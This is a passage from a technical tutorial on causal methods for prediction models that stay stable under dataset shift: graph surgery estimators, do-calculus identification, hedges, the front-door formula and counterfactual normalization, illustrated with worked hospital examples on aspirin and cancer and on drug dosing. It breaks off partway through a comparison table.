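In the original aspirin graph, chest pain (C) is the only feature that is not mutable, so Z is either empty or contains just C. If Z is empty, the prediction is the base rate of 0.25 for everyone. If Z contains C, the predictions are those in the table above. Step 7 adds the rule with the flat prior. In the source hospital, the expected squared errors of these three rules are 0.188, 0.150 and 0.184, so with enough data the algorithm returns the second rule, which uses chest pain.

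All the candidates are stable, so the validation data are used only to choose among them. Liu and colleagues dispute this method because the candidate with the lowest error in the source environment may not have the lowest worst-case error.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound (Theorem 1), meaning that any predictor it returns is stable. Every candidate sets at least the mutable variables by intervention, so Proposition 1 applies. The identification routine is also sound, so the formula it returns equals the interventional distribution.

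The algorithm is also complete (Theorem 2), so if it fails, no stable graph surgery estimator exists for that diagram. This follows because the search is exhaustive and, by an earlier result, the identification routine finds a formula whenever there is one. Other kinds of stable predictor may still exist, such as those that rely on linear mechanisms.

The completeness proof assumes a search over every intervention that includes the mutable variables, but the algorithm as printed starts only from the mutable variables. Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure*, point this out in a footnote and analyse the wider search instead. The difference matters because setting an extra variable deletes more arrows, which can make an unidentifiable distribution identifiable.

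The wider search is also slower. If n features are neither mutable nor the target, the printed algorithm tries 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,024 for ten features. The wider search can set each of these features from outside, condition on it or leave it out, which gives 3ⁿ combinations, or 59,049 for ten features and about 200 trillion for thirty. When Lee and colleagues tested the wider search on random graphs with 32 observed variables, it found no predictor in the first 100 seconds.

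Their own method, ID4IP, avoids most of this work. It starts with the largest group of variables that influence the target and are connected to it by paths of two-headed arrows that stay inside the group. If S points at any member of the group, ID4IP stops because no estimator of the kind they seek exists, as Lee and colleagues prove. Otherwise, it intervenes on the group's direct causes and predicts from the group's members, adding features one at a time according to the loss. It then tries larger groups that include effects of the target or variables that share a hidden cause with it.

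The number of steps ID4IP takes grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, not counting calls to the identification routine. Lee and colleagues compared ID4IP with exhaustive search on data based on Alarm, a published patient-monitoring network, with 28 observed variables and a two-minute limit. ID4IP reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, and the exhaustive search reached 0.57 because it ran out of time. On a network of 11 proteins, small enough to search fully, both scored 0.80.

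ID4IP always finds at least one estimator if one exists, but not necessarily the best one. Lee and colleagues also define these estimators more narrowly. They exclude the base rate. They also never set the target from outside, so under their definition no estimator exists when the target is mutable, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues would return the rule with the flat prior.

### Conditional predictors as a special case

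Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every stable conditional predictor P(T | Z) equals an interventional distribution that their graph surgery algorithm considers. A modeller who switches from choosing stable features to graph surgery therefore loses none of those predictors.

To see why, first consider the mutable features in Z. Conditioning on such a feature could give a different prediction from setting it only if an open path linked the feature to the target T and entered the feature through an arrow, for example from a hidden common cause. But S also has an arrow into the feature, so conditioning on the feature would open a path from S to T through it. This would contradict the assumption that P(T | Z) is stable. Conditioning on these features therefore gives the same prediction as setting them.

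Setting a mutable variable outside Z could change the prediction only if that variable influenced the target, or if it influenced a feature in Z and also had an open path to the target. In both cases a path would run from S through the variable to T, and P(T | Z) would again be unstable. We can therefore set all the remaining mutable variables without changing the prediction. If W stands for the immutable features in Z, then P(T | Z) = P(T | W, do(M)).

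In the mouse experiment, a simple case, the drug acts on X1 and X3, and the stable conditional predictor of X2 uses X1 alone. Intervening on both X1 and X3 deletes the arrow X2 → X3, so X3 no longer carries information about X2, and the prediction reduces to P(X2 | X1).

The reverse does not hold, as the front-door graph shows. Surgery can also use more information when a good stable set exists. Lee and colleagues describe a model that predicts the severity of pneumonia from asthma, an X-ray and the hospital's equipment, where the equipment is mutable. These three features form a stable set. Adding a record of intensive care would make the predictor unstable, because conditioning on it creates an association between severity and equipment. If we intervene to set the equipment, that association disappears and the model can use all four features.

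### Fitting the estimator

Fitting a conditional predictor takes a single model of the target given the chosen features, while graph surgery usually requires several models. The aspirin formula, for example, needs the rate of cancer, P(T), and the distribution of chest pain given cancer and aspirin, P(C | T, A). One can estimate each term with any suitable method.

Data from one source environment can be enough to fit the graph surgery estimator, because a stable distribution is the same in every environment. Methods that search for stable features by comparing environments need more than one. In simulations, Subbaswamy and colleagues fitted the graph surgery estimator to 1,000 examples from one environment and gave the competing methods 10,000 examples from ten.

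The source data must still contain every relevant combination of values. If none of the source hospital's cancer patients took aspirin, its records would contain no evidence about P(C | T=1, A=1), and the formula would not work for patients who take aspirin without further assumptions about how aspirin works.

With yes-or-no variables, P(C | T, A) is four numbers, but it is much harder to estimate when the feature is complex. For the chest X-ray example, Subbaswamy and colleagues show that intervening on the image's style gives a stable distribution that still uses the X-ray. The formula for this distribution includes the probability of a particular X-ray given pneumonia and style. Estimating that probability requires modelling how whole images vary, whereas a conventional classifier only has to separate images with pneumonia from images without it.

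Some formulas also contain a sum over the values of a variable, or an integral if the variable is continuous. To predict bicycle rentals from the weather, Subbaswamy and colleagues assumed that each term was linear with normally distributed noise, and approximated the integral with 10,000 random draws (a Monte Carlo estimate). If the assumed form is wrong, the fitted predictor can be inaccurate even though the formula is stable.

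In graphs like the aspirin one, weighting the records avoids the need to model the symptoms. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) proposes this for problems where a *nuisance*, such as the style of an image, has a changing association with the target. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) gives the formula for the weights. In the notation used here, each record gets the weight

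P(T) / P(T | A).

The weighted data then have the distribution of the hypothetical hospital in which aspirin is unrelated to cancer. Of every 1,000 aspirin takers in the source hospital, 170 have both cancer and chest pain, and 66 have chest pain without cancer. The weights are 0.25 / 0.34 ≈ 0.74 for the first group and 0.75 / 0.66 ≈ 1.14 for the second, so the weighted counts are 125 and 75. The share with cancer is 125 / 200 = 0.625, as before.

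A developer can therefore estimate P(T | A), compute the weights and fit one ordinary regression of cancer on aspirin and chest pain. For a mutable target, replacing P(T) with 0.5 in the weights gives the rule with the flat prior. If cancer is rare among aspirin takers or among other patients, the weights become very large and the result depends heavily on a few records. The method also relies on the formula P(T) · P(C | T, A), which is correct for this graph but not for every graph.

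## When the interventional distribution can be computed from training data

Proposition 1 guarantees that the interventional distribution is the same in every hospital, but a developer still has to compute it from the training records. Those records come from a hospital where nobody intervened, and they leave out the hidden variables, so the distribution may not be identifiable.

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines a quantity as identifiable from a causal graph if any two models that fit the graph and have the same distribution over the observed variables also give the same value for the quantity. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is therefore enough to find two such models that give different values for it.

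### Two models with the same data

Suppose a treatment A may affect an outcome T, and a hidden variable U affects both. The graph has the arrows A → T and A ↔ T, and A is mutable. In both models below, U is a fair coin flip and A = U, so patients receive the treatment exactly when U = 1.

- In the *hidden-cause model*, T = U. The treatment has no effect. (An arrow in a causal graph allows an effect but does not require one.)
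- In the *treatment model*, T = A. The treatment fully determines the outcome.

The records look the same in both models. Half of the patients have A=0 and T=0, and the other half have A=1 and T=1. If we set A to 1 for everyone, the outcome in the hidden-cause model still follows the coin, so P(T=1 | do(A=1)) is one half. In the treatment model, this probability is 1.

This matters as soon as the policy changes. If a new hospital assigns the treatment by tossing a separate coin, half of its treated patients have T=1 under the hidden-cause model, and all of them do under the treatment model. Each model has a stable interventional distribution, but the developer cannot tell which model to use, even with a million more records.

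The proof still works after a small change that makes every combination of A and T possible. Without the change, no patient has A=1 and T=0, and Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, rule out such cases by requiring every combination of observed values to have a positive probability. Reversing the outcome at random in 10% of patients meets this requirement. T then matches A in 90% of the records under both models, but P(T=1 | do(A=1)) is 0.5 under one model and 0.9 under the other.

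### The three rules of do-calculus

To prove that a quantity is identifiable, we need a formula for it that contains no interventions. Pearl's *do-calculus* (1995) has three rules for deriving one. Each rule lets us rewrite an expression if certain variables are d-separated in an edited copy of the graph. Below, X, Y, Z and W are any disjoint sets of variables, and Y ⊥ Z | X, W means that conditioning on X and W blocks every path between Y and Z.

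1. We can add or drop an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y ⊥ Z | X, W after we delete all arrows into X.
2. We can exchange an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if Y ⊥ Z | X, W after we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.
3. We can add or drop an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y ⊥ Z | X, W after we delete all arrows into X and all arrows into those members of Z that do not influence W. (We check for influence on W in the graph without the arrows into X.)

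In the aspirin graph, deleting the arrows into aspirin disconnects S, so rule 1 gives P(T | C, do(A), S) = P(T | C, do(A)), which is the stability result again.

By rule 2, P(C | T, do(A)) = P(C | T, A). Once we delete the arrow from aspirin to chest pain, the only path left between them is A ← K → T → C, and conditioning on cancer blocks it. By rule 3, P(T | do(A)) = P(T), because without the arrows into aspirin the only path to cancer runs through chest pain, where two arrows meet. Multiplying the two results gives

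P(T, C | do(A)) = P(T | do(A)) · P(C | T, do(A)) = P(T) · P(C | T, A),

which is the formula we found earlier by summing over smoking.

Huang and Valtorta, and separately Shpitser and Pearl, proved in 2006 that these rules are complete: if a quantity is identifiable, some sequence of the three rules, combined with ordinary probability calculations, removes every intervention from it. But Tikka and Karvanen (2018) point out in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* that the rules do not directly indicate whether such a sequence exists. Failing to find one therefore does not show that the quantity is unidentifiable.

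### The identification algorithm

An algorithm can determine whether the interventional distribution is computable from the training data. It relies on Tian and Pearl's idea of sorting the observed variables into groups that share hidden causes, called *c-components* (short for confounded components). Two variables belong to the same c-component if they are connected by a path consisting only of two-headed arrows. A variable with no two-headed arrows forms its own c-component.

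The distribution of the observed variables is a product with one factor for each group. A group's factor is the distribution its members would have if we set all the other variables from outside. Tian and Pearl prove that we can always compute these factors. To compute a group's factor, we list all the variables so that causes come before their effects, take the probability of each variable in the group given all the variables before it in the list, and multiply these probabilities.

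In the aspirin graph, aspirin (A) and cancer (T) share a hidden cause, so the groups are {A, T} and {C}. With the order A, T, C, the factor for {A, T} is P(A) · P(T | A), which equals P(A, T), and the factor for {C} is P(C | A, T).

When an intervention splits a group, we may need the factor for only part of it. Subbaswamy and colleagues use a version of the algorithm that handles this case as follows.

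1. Replace the hidden variables with two-headed arrows. This is the *latent projection*, the same operation that begins the graph surgery algorithm.
2. Delete the variables we intervene on. Of the others, keep the outcomes we are asking about and everything that still influences them.
3. Split the remaining variables into groups linked by two-headed arrows. The answer is the product of the factors for these groups, summed over any variables we did not ask about.
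4. To find the factor for one of these groups, return to the full graph and remove the variables outside the group one at a time. We may remove a variable B if none of its direct effects belongs to B's own group in the current graph. To do so, divide the current distribution by the factor for B's group, then multiply by the sum of that factor over all values of B.
5. Stop when only the group is left. If other variables are left and none of them meets the condition in step 4, report failure.

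To compute P(T, C | do(A)), we delete aspirin from the graph. The remaining variables, cancer and chest pain, have no two-headed arrow between them, so each needs its own factor. Chest pain forms its own group in the full graph, so its factor is P(C | T, A).

For the cancer factor, we have to remove chest pain and aspirin. Chest pain has no effects, so we can remove it, which leaves P(A, T). Aspirin's only direct effect was chest pain, so we can now remove aspirin too by summing over its values. In the source hospital, 8% of all patients have cancer and do not take aspirin, and 17% have cancer and take it, so the sum is 25%, the base rate of cancer. The product of the two factors is P(T) · P(C | T, A).

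The same procedure fails on the graph of the two models. To find P(T | do(A)), we would have to remove A, but T is a direct effect of A and belongs to the same group.

Rule 2 also justifies the step in which the graph surgery algorithm converts a conditional prediction into a joint distribution. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) prove that the conditional distribution is identifiable exactly when that joint distribution is, so the conversion doesn't rule out any identifiable conditional distribution. The proof was needed because, as they also show, an algorithm Tian proposed for conditional queries in 2004 sometimes returns a formula for a distribution that is not identifiable.

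### Why failure is final

The algorithm is complete, so if it fails, no other method can compute the distribution from the same graph and data. This is because it fails only when the graph contains a structure called a *hedge*. A hedge consists of an outer set of variables and a smaller set inside it. Two-headed arrows connect the variables within each set, and the arrows in both sets lead to the same final variables, which influence the outcome. Only the outer set contains variables we intervene on. In the graph of the two models, the outer set is {A, T} and the inner set is {T}.

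Shpitser and Pearl show how to turn any hedge into two models that produce the same data. Every variable is 0 or 1, and the hidden variables are fair coin flips. In one model, each observed variable is 1 if an odd number of its direct causes are 1. The other model is the same, except that variables in the inner set do not depend on their causes in the rest of the outer set. The intervention has different results in the two models, so the data cannot determine its result.

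Running the ID algorithm is more reliable than looking for hedges by eye. Shpitser and Pearl state that a distribution is identifiable only if there is no hedge for it or for any query that uses fewer of its interventions or outcomes. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (2023) gives a counterexample in which a distribution under two interventions is identifiable, although there is a hedge for the same outcome under one of them. A hedge for the query itself still proves that the query is not identifiable.

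Tian and Pearl give a simpler test for a single mutable variable M. The joint distribution of all the other variables under do(M) is identifiable if and only if no path of two-headed arrows connects M to any of its direct effects. The aspirin graph meets this condition because chest pain is aspirin's only direct effect and no two-headed arrow touches it.

Another hidden cause can undo that result. Heart disease can cause chest pain and is a reason to take aspirin. If the records do not show who has heart disease, the graph needs another two-headed arrow, A ↔ C. It then fails the test, and P(T | C, do(A)) is no longer identifiable. The algorithm can still find P(T | do(A)), but that is just the base rate of 25%, so graph surgery loses all its advantage over conditioning.

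Dropping chest pain made the distribution identifiable in that example, but in other graphs adding a feature does. Suppose a drug's dose affects recovery only through the drug's level in the blood, and doctors lower the dose for patients with poor kidney function, which also slows the drug's removal from the blood. If nobody recorded kidney function, the effect of the dose on recovery is not identifiable. But if kidney function affects recovery only through the blood level, conditioning on that level makes the dose irrelevant, and the prediction is P(recovery | blood level). Shpitser and Pearl use a graph of this form to show that conditioning can help. Because adding a feature can help or hurt, the graph surgery algorithm has to try many sets of features.

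### The front-door formula

The front-door graph, S → M → Z → T with a hidden common cause of M and T, has no stable set of features. In the medical example, M is the dose, Z is the blood level, T is recovery, and the hidden common cause is severity.

We want P(T | Z, do(M)). Once we have set the dose, observing the blood level and setting it give the same prediction, so Z moves into the intervention. Only T then remains, and we need its factor. The groups in the full graph are {M, T} and {Z}. We can remove Z, because its direct effect T is in the other group, and this leaves P(M) · P(T | M, Z). With Z gone, M has no direct effects left, so we can remove it by summing over its values m:

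P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σₘ P(T | m, Z) · P(m).

Among patients who received the same dose, blood level is unrelated to severity, so each term shows how recovery depends on blood level without confounding by severity. Weighting each term by the proportion of patients who received that dose restores the population's mix of severities.

Both P(T | m, Z) and P(m) depend on the hospital's dosing policy, yet their combination does not. We can check this with made-up numbers. Let U be 1 for a mild illness and 0 for a severe one, each with probability one half. Let M=1 be a high dose and Z=1 a high blood level, and let the probability of recovery be

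P(T=1 | Z, U) = 0.1 + 0.3Z + 0.5U.

Hospital 1 gives the high dose mainly to mildly ill patients, who tolerate it better. Hospital 2 gives it mainly to severely ill patients.

| Probability | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High dose, mildly ill patients | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| High dose, severely ill patients | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| High dose, all patients | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mild illness among patients on the high dose | 0.9 | 0.25 |
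| Mild illness among patients on the low dose | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Recovery with high dose and high blood level | 0.85 | 0.525 |
| Recovery with low dose and high blood level | 0.45 | 0.733 |

For a patient with a high blood level, the formula gives

Hospital 1: 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.65

Hospital 2: 0.525 × 0.4 + 0.733 × 0.6 = 0.65.

All the terms have changed, but the sum is still 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, as it would be under any policy. The share of mildly ill patients at each dose depends on the policy, but averaging over the doses always gives the overall share, which is one half everywhere.

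A model that conditions on the blood level alone would not be stable. If 80% of patients on the high dose and 20% of those on the low dose reach a high blood level, P(T=1 | Z=1) is 0.77 in Hospital 1 and 0.58 in Hospital 2.

Both terms of the formula must also come from the same data. Updating only P(m), the more accessible term, after moving the tool from Hospital 1 to Hospital 2 would give 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.61, which is wrong, with an error that depends on both policies. The finished predictor needs no update. It also does not require a new patient's dose as input, because the formula has already averaged over doses.

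Larger graphs can hide the same structure. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) gives a graphical criterion for finding those that reduce to the front-door setting.

### Gaining identifiability by setting the target

As one of Subbaswamy and colleagues' graphs showed, setting the target from outside can help even when its mechanism is the same everywhere.

If we drop the assumption that aspirin has no effect on lung cancer, the aspirin graph gains the arrow A → T alongside the existing A ↔ T. Aspirin and cancer then have the same graph as the variables in the two models, and chest pain is an effect of both. We can't tell from the records how much of the association between aspirin and cancer is due to smoking and how much to aspirin, so neither P(T | do(A)) nor P(T | C, do(A)) is identifiable.

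If we set cancer as well as aspirin, we delete every arrow into cancer, so it no longer matters what caused the association. Only the factor for chest pain remains, and it is still P(C | T, A). Two people who disagree about whether aspirin causes or prevents lung cancer can compute it from the same records and get the same answer.

Rescaling then gives the same flat-prior prediction as before, 0.83 for the patient with aspirin and chest pain, with the same calibration problem.

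This works only if the records include some effect of the target, T. Subbaswamy and colleagues' algorithm skips any candidate whose predicted variables don't include a direct effect of T. In the original graph of the two models, T has no effects, so setting T leaves no variables to predict it from.

### Options when no formula exists

If every candidate fails, the developer needs more information. One option is to measure another variable, which does not have to be the hidden common cause. Without the blood level, the front-door graph reduces to M → T and M ↔ T, the same graph as the two models. Recording the blood level, a step between dose and recovery, makes the distribution identifiable even though severity is still unrecorded. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) automates this kind of search with an algorithm that collects hedges and looks for an arrow whose mechanism researchers could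 refine so that no hedge remains.

An experiment is more expensive but more powerful. If one hospital assigned aspirin at random, its records would follow P(T, C | do(A)). An ordinary model fitted to those records to predict cancer from aspirin and chest pain would be stable, even if heart disease causes some of the pain. If nobody can randomise the mutable variable, an experiment on a different one may be enough. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022) provides algorithms that choose which variables to intervene on so that no hedge remains. Their running time grows with the third or fifth power of the number of variables. Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* that do-calculus remains complete for conditional predictions when researchers combine experimental and ordinary records.

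The developer can also settle for a range. In the example with two models, half of the patients received the treatment, and all of those treated had T=1. The others could have had any outcome under treatment, so P(T=1 | do(A=1)) lies between 0.5 and 1. The two models give the two ends of this range, so it can't be narrowed without further assumptions. *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Tian, Kang and Pearl, 2006) derives inequalities that bound effects no experiment has measured directly. Methods for partial transportability bound a predictor's error in a new environment.

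### Values that the training data lack

The algorithm's guarantee also depends on the source data containing every relevant combination of values. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that the algorithm is unsound otherwise. In its example, the algorithm classifies a distribution as identifiable but returns a formula that conditions on a combination of values with probability zero. The formula is undefined, and two models with the same data imply different distributions.

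Different formulas require different combinations to occur. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows how to find the requirements from a particular run of the algorithm. The front-door formula can make a prediction for a given blood level only if that level occurs at every dose the hospital uses. If the low dose never produces a high blood level, P(T | M=0, Z=1) is undefined, so the formula can't make a prediction for patients with a high level. This is a real risk when the dose largely determines the blood level. But if the hospital gives every patient the high dose, the sum has only one term and is still 0.65.

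Differences between hospitals raise the same issue. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) studies predictions under a changed policy and separates two conditions. The outcome's mechanism must be the same, and every input that can occur in the new setting must also be possible in the training data. A selection diagram shows only whether the mechanism is the same. If the target hospital introduces a new dose of aspirin, the diagram implies that its effect on pain is the same in both hospitals, but the source records contain nobody who has taken that dose. The training data may include inputs that never occur in the new setting, so a source hospital that prescribes aspirin can supply the formula for one that never does.

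The interventional distribution is hard to estimate when some combinations are rare, even if none has probability zero. Suppose the source hospital has 10,000 patients and gives aspirin to one in 1,000, regardless of smoking. About ten patients take aspirin, and two or three of them have cancer. The formula P(T) · P(C | T, A) is correct, but the developer has only those two or three people from whom to estimate how often cancer patients on aspirin have chest pain.

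### Using unlabelled records from the new hospital

Identification from source data alone gives the same prediction for every hospital. A recent result is meant to give the best prediction for a particular hospital, using records from that hospital that do not include the target. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, studies sensors that measure air pollution. The amount of pollution and the weather may change between settings, but a sensor's response to a given amount of pollution in given weather stays the same.

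Chest pain can play the part of the sensor reading, with cancer as the quantity it measures and aspirin as the weather. In the target hospital, 16.4% of aspirin takers have chest pain. The source records show that aspirin takers have pain in 50% of cases with cancer and 10% of cases without it. If q is the unknown share of the target hospital's aspirin takers who have cancer, then

0.5q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.164,

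so q = 0.16. As before, this share leads to the correct risk of 0.49 for a patient with aspirin and chest pain. The calculation would work even if cancer had become more or less common, and nobody in the target hospital had to be diagnosed first.

The interventional distribution can be computed from training data under two conditions, given in a lemma that Choi presents as an application of established results. First, different distributions of the target must produce different distributions of the measurement in every context. This would fail if aspirin removed all chest pain, because the pain rate would then carry no information about q. Second, the new setting must not contain outcomes that were impossible in the training data.

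Weak measurements also magnify errors. With 1,000 aspirin takers in the target hospital, the standard error of the pain rate is about 1.2 percentage points. Solving for q divides this error by 0.4, the difference between the two pain rates, so the estimate of q is 16% with a standard error of about 3 points.

Choi tested the method on air-quality data by constructing *prediction intervals*, ranges meant to contain the true value with a chosen frequency. When Choi created shifts that kept the sensors' response fixed, the intervals contained the true value more often than those of competing methods, but they were longer. In real transfers from spring to autumn and from one year to the next, the intervals contained the true value much less often than intended. Sensors age and technicians recalibrate them, so a sensor response that seems fixed by physics may need its own arrow from S.

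## Predicting with counterfactual features

Unlike graph surgery, counterfactual normalization corrects the features in a patient's record before fitting an ordinary model to them. The developer must first decide which features to correct and for which influences. Subbaswamy and Saria provide three algorithms that determine this from the causal graph.

### Dropping features and restoring some of them

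The search starts with every observed feature in the model. Subbaswamy and Saria call a path unstable if it passes through a hidden variable or through the process that selected patients for the dataset, since either may differ between hospitals. A feature is *vulnerable* if an open unstable path connects it to the target. Algorithm 1 checks the open paths from the target, shortest first, and drops the feature at the end of each unstable path.

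In the aspirin graph, the path T ← K → A has two arrows, so the algorithm removes aspirin first. Aspirin had been blocking the longer path T ← K → A → C, and removing it opens that path. The algorithm then removes chest pain, which leaves no features. This agrees with the earlier finding that only the base rate is stable. The algorithm never has to go back to shorter paths, because Subbaswamy and Saria prove that removing a feature can only open unstable paths longer than the one that led to its removal.

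This definition of an unstable path is cruder than a selection diagram, in which a modeller can state that a hidden variable has the same influence everywhere. Algorithm 1 would still treat that variable's influence as unstable, so it may drop features that are safe to use.

Algorithm 2, called *node-splitting*, adds a corrected feature to the graph. To correct chest pain for aspirin:

1. Add a node C(A=∅) for the pain the patient would have had without aspirin.
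2. Take the arrows into C from all its other causes, here cancer and the noise term, and point them at the new node instead.
3. Draw an arrow from the new node to C, and keep the arrow from aspirin to C.

The graph now contains T → C(A=∅) → C ← A ← K → T. It describes the same data as before and still includes the prescribing policy. The only difference is that recorded pain, C, now has two causes, the pain without aspirin, C(A=∅), and the aspirin, A, which together determine it exactly.

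Algorithm 3 reconsiders the dropped features one at a time, effects before causes, and treats each as follows.

- If it has no open stable path to the target, it stays out.
- If it no longer has an open unstable path, it returns unchanged.
- If all its open unstable paths enter it through observed causes, the algorithm splits its node and adds the corrected version.
- In any other case, it stays out.

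Chest pain meets the third condition because its only unstable path enters through aspirin. We leave aspirin out as a feature because its only remaining open path runs through smoking. The final model predicts cancer from corrected pain alone, although computing the correction still requires knowing whether the patient takes aspirin. We consider effects before their causes because adding a corrected feature can open a stable path to one of its causes, which is then worth restoring too.

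Subbaswamy and Saria also work through a larger version of their meningitis example, with age, heart disease, treatment and blood pressure as features. Smoking, which is unobserved, relates to heart disease differently across hospitals. Algorithm 1 keeps only age. Algorithm 3 then adds back blood pressure, corrected for heart disease and treatment.

### Why only paths through causes can be cut

After node-splitting, the unstable path from corrected pain to cancer is C(A=∅) → C ← A ← K → T. The path is blocked at recorded pain, C, because two arrows meet there and C is no longer in the model. Knowing only a patient's pain without aspirin would reveal nothing about whether the patient takes aspirin, apart from what that pain implies about cancer.

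Now suppose the dataset contains only admitted patients, and that both chest pain and cancer make admission more likely. Any analysis then conditions on admission, which opens the path C → admission ← T. The strength of the resulting association depends on the admission policy. Node-splitting turns the path into C(A=∅) → C → admission ← T. Recorded pain, C, is now the middle of a chain, and the chain stays open unless the analysis conditions on C. Correcting pain for its causes does not remove the effect that recorded pain had on admission, so Algorithm 3 leaves pain out.

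Counterfactual features also cannot remove a path that enters through a hidden cause, because subtracting a cause's effect requires a recorded value of that cause for each patient.

### Correcting a pain score for aspirin

The yes-or-no version of the aspirin example does not suit this method. There, aspirin lowers the probability of pain by 0.4 in patients with cancer and by 0.2 in the others, so the effects of cancer and aspirin do not simply add up. Let C instead be a pain score that can take any value, with

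C = 2 + 4T − 3A + U.

Cancer adds four points and aspirin removes three. The noise U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and is independent of T and A. Smoking, cancer and prescribing follow the same probabilities as before.

We first regress C on T and A, using the source hospital's records. With enough data, the coefficient of aspirin is −3, as it would be in the target hospital, because smoking doesn't help predict pain once we know whether the patient has cancer. If we left cancer out of the regression, the coefficient would be −2.28 in the source hospital and −3.72 in the target hospital, because aspirin takers have cancer more often than other patients in the source hospital and less often in the target hospital.

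We then compute a remainder for every patient,

R = C + 3A,

which is the patient's pain score with the estimated effect of aspirin taken out. The regression needed the diagnosis, but this step does not, so we can apply it to new patients. Finally, we fit a logistic regression of cancer on R alone. In a large sample, the log odds of cancer come out as R − 5.10.

A patient who takes aspirin and has a pain score of 3 has R = 6 and a predicted risk of 0.71. A patient with a score of 6 and no aspirin gets the same prediction. Among patients who take aspirin and have a score of 3, the true frequency of cancer is 0.79 in the source hospital and 0.58 in the target hospital, so the stable prediction again matches neither.

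A conventional logistic regression on C and A treats taking aspirin as equivalent to about 4 extra points of pain when trained in the source hospital, and about 2 when trained in the target hospital. The drug hides 3 points of pain in both hospitals, and the differences from 3 reflect who receives prescriptions. Counterfactual normalization removes the effect of prescribing by fixing the figure at 3.

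The correction also makes patients with and without cancer easier to tell apart by their pain scores. Subbaswamy and Saria measure this with Fisher's discriminant ratio, the squared difference between two group averages divided by the sum of the groups' variances. In the source hospital, the ratio rises from 0.88 for recorded pain to 2 for corrected pain because differences in aspirin use no longer add to the spread within each group. They therefore suggest that developers may also want to correct for observed causes that are not on any unstable path.

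### Why it gives the same answer as graph surgery

Under additive noise, the corrected feature leads to exactly the same predictions as the graph surgery estimator. Write the equation for pain as

C = g(T) + h(A) + U,

where g and h can be any functions and U is independent of T and A. The remainder is R = C − h(A) = g(T) + U. If p is the density of the noise, then for a patient with pain c, aspirin use a and remainder r = c − h(a),

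P(C=c | T=t, A=a) = p(c − h(a) − g(t)) = p(r − g(t)).

Graph surgery gives each value t of the target a weight of P(T=t) · P(C=c | T=t, A=a), which is now P(T=t) · p(r − g(t)). Pain and aspirin enter this expression only through r. The density of R among patients with T=t is also p(r − g(t)), so Bayes' rule applied to R produces the same weights. After rescaling,

P(T | C, do(A)) = P(T | R).

To fit a predictor with graph surgery, a developer has to model how pain is distributed given cancer and aspirin. With counterfactual normalization, the developer only has to estimate the average effect of aspirin and then train an ordinary classifier, which is much easier if additivity holds.

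Additivity can help even when graph surgery fails. In the earlier example, unrecorded heart disease both causes chest pain and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Regressing pain on cancer and aspirin also fails here, because the aspirin coefficient includes some of the pain caused by heart disease. But if a randomised trial elsewhere has measured how many points of pain aspirin relieves, we can add those points back to the scores of patients who took it. The corrected score then depends only on cancer, heart disease and noise. The prescribing policy affects none of these, so P(T | R) is stable and we can fit it from the source records. This goes beyond Subbaswamy and Saria's procedure, which estimates the equation from the training data.

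### The price of the correction

Suppose aspirin relieves three points of ordinary pain but only one point of pain in patients with cancer. An additive regression in the source hospital would then estimate a single effect of about 2.5 points. The corrected pain scores of patients with cancer would average 7.5 if they took aspirin and 6 if they did not. Aspirin takers make up 68% of cancer patients in the source hospital and 32% in the target hospital, so the average corrected score of cancer patients would be 7.1 in the source hospital and 6.5 in the target, and the feature would again depend on the prescribing policy.

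An average effect that is the same with and without cancer is not quite enough either. If aspirin works well for some people and not at all for others, the corrected scores of aspirin takers are more spread out than those of other patients, so the overall spread depends on how many people take aspirin. Bounded scales cause another problem. On a scale from 0 to 10, a patient on aspirin who reports no pain gets a corrected score of 3, but could have scored anything from 0 to 3 without the drug.

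Subbaswamy and colleagues present this as a main reason to prefer graph surgery. The graph surgery estimator uses P(C | T, A) directly, so a developer can fit it with any flexible model, including one in which aspirin works differently in cancer patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues overstate the assumption behind counterfactual normalization when they call it linearity. Subbaswamy and Saria assume only that the effects of different causes add up, and in one of their own simulations the effect of a treatment decays exponentially with time. But additivity is still a biological assumption that graph surgery does not require.

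The correction also depends on good records of the causes. People can buy aspirin without a prescription, so the hospital may have no record of it and their pain values would go uncorrected. Errors in the fitted equation also make the correction less accurate. When Subbaswamy and Saria added enough random error to the corrected values in a simulation, the resulting model did worse in the new hospital than one that used the unstable features.

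Finally, the method does not adjust for changes in the target's own mechanism. If the cancer risks of smokers and non-smokers both doubled, the true risk for patients with R = 6 would rise from 0.71 to 0.88, but the model would still predict 0.71. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider it a further advantage of graph surgery that it can handle such changes by also intervening on the target. A developer could do something similar with the remainder, since the distribution of R given T does not change. Combining that distribution with a flat prior on T gives 0.88 for these patients whatever the cancer rate, but has the calibration problem described earlier.

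### Conditioning, intervening and deleting single arrows

If graph surgery gives the same predictions as counterfactuals with fewer assumptions, using counterfactuals is justified only in graphs where the two methods differ. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) makes that case by ranking conditioning, interventions and counterfactuals in a hierarchy of stable distributions.

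| Level | Form of the distribution | Effect on the graph | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditional | P(T \| Z) | Blocks whole paths | Only data on the variables involved |
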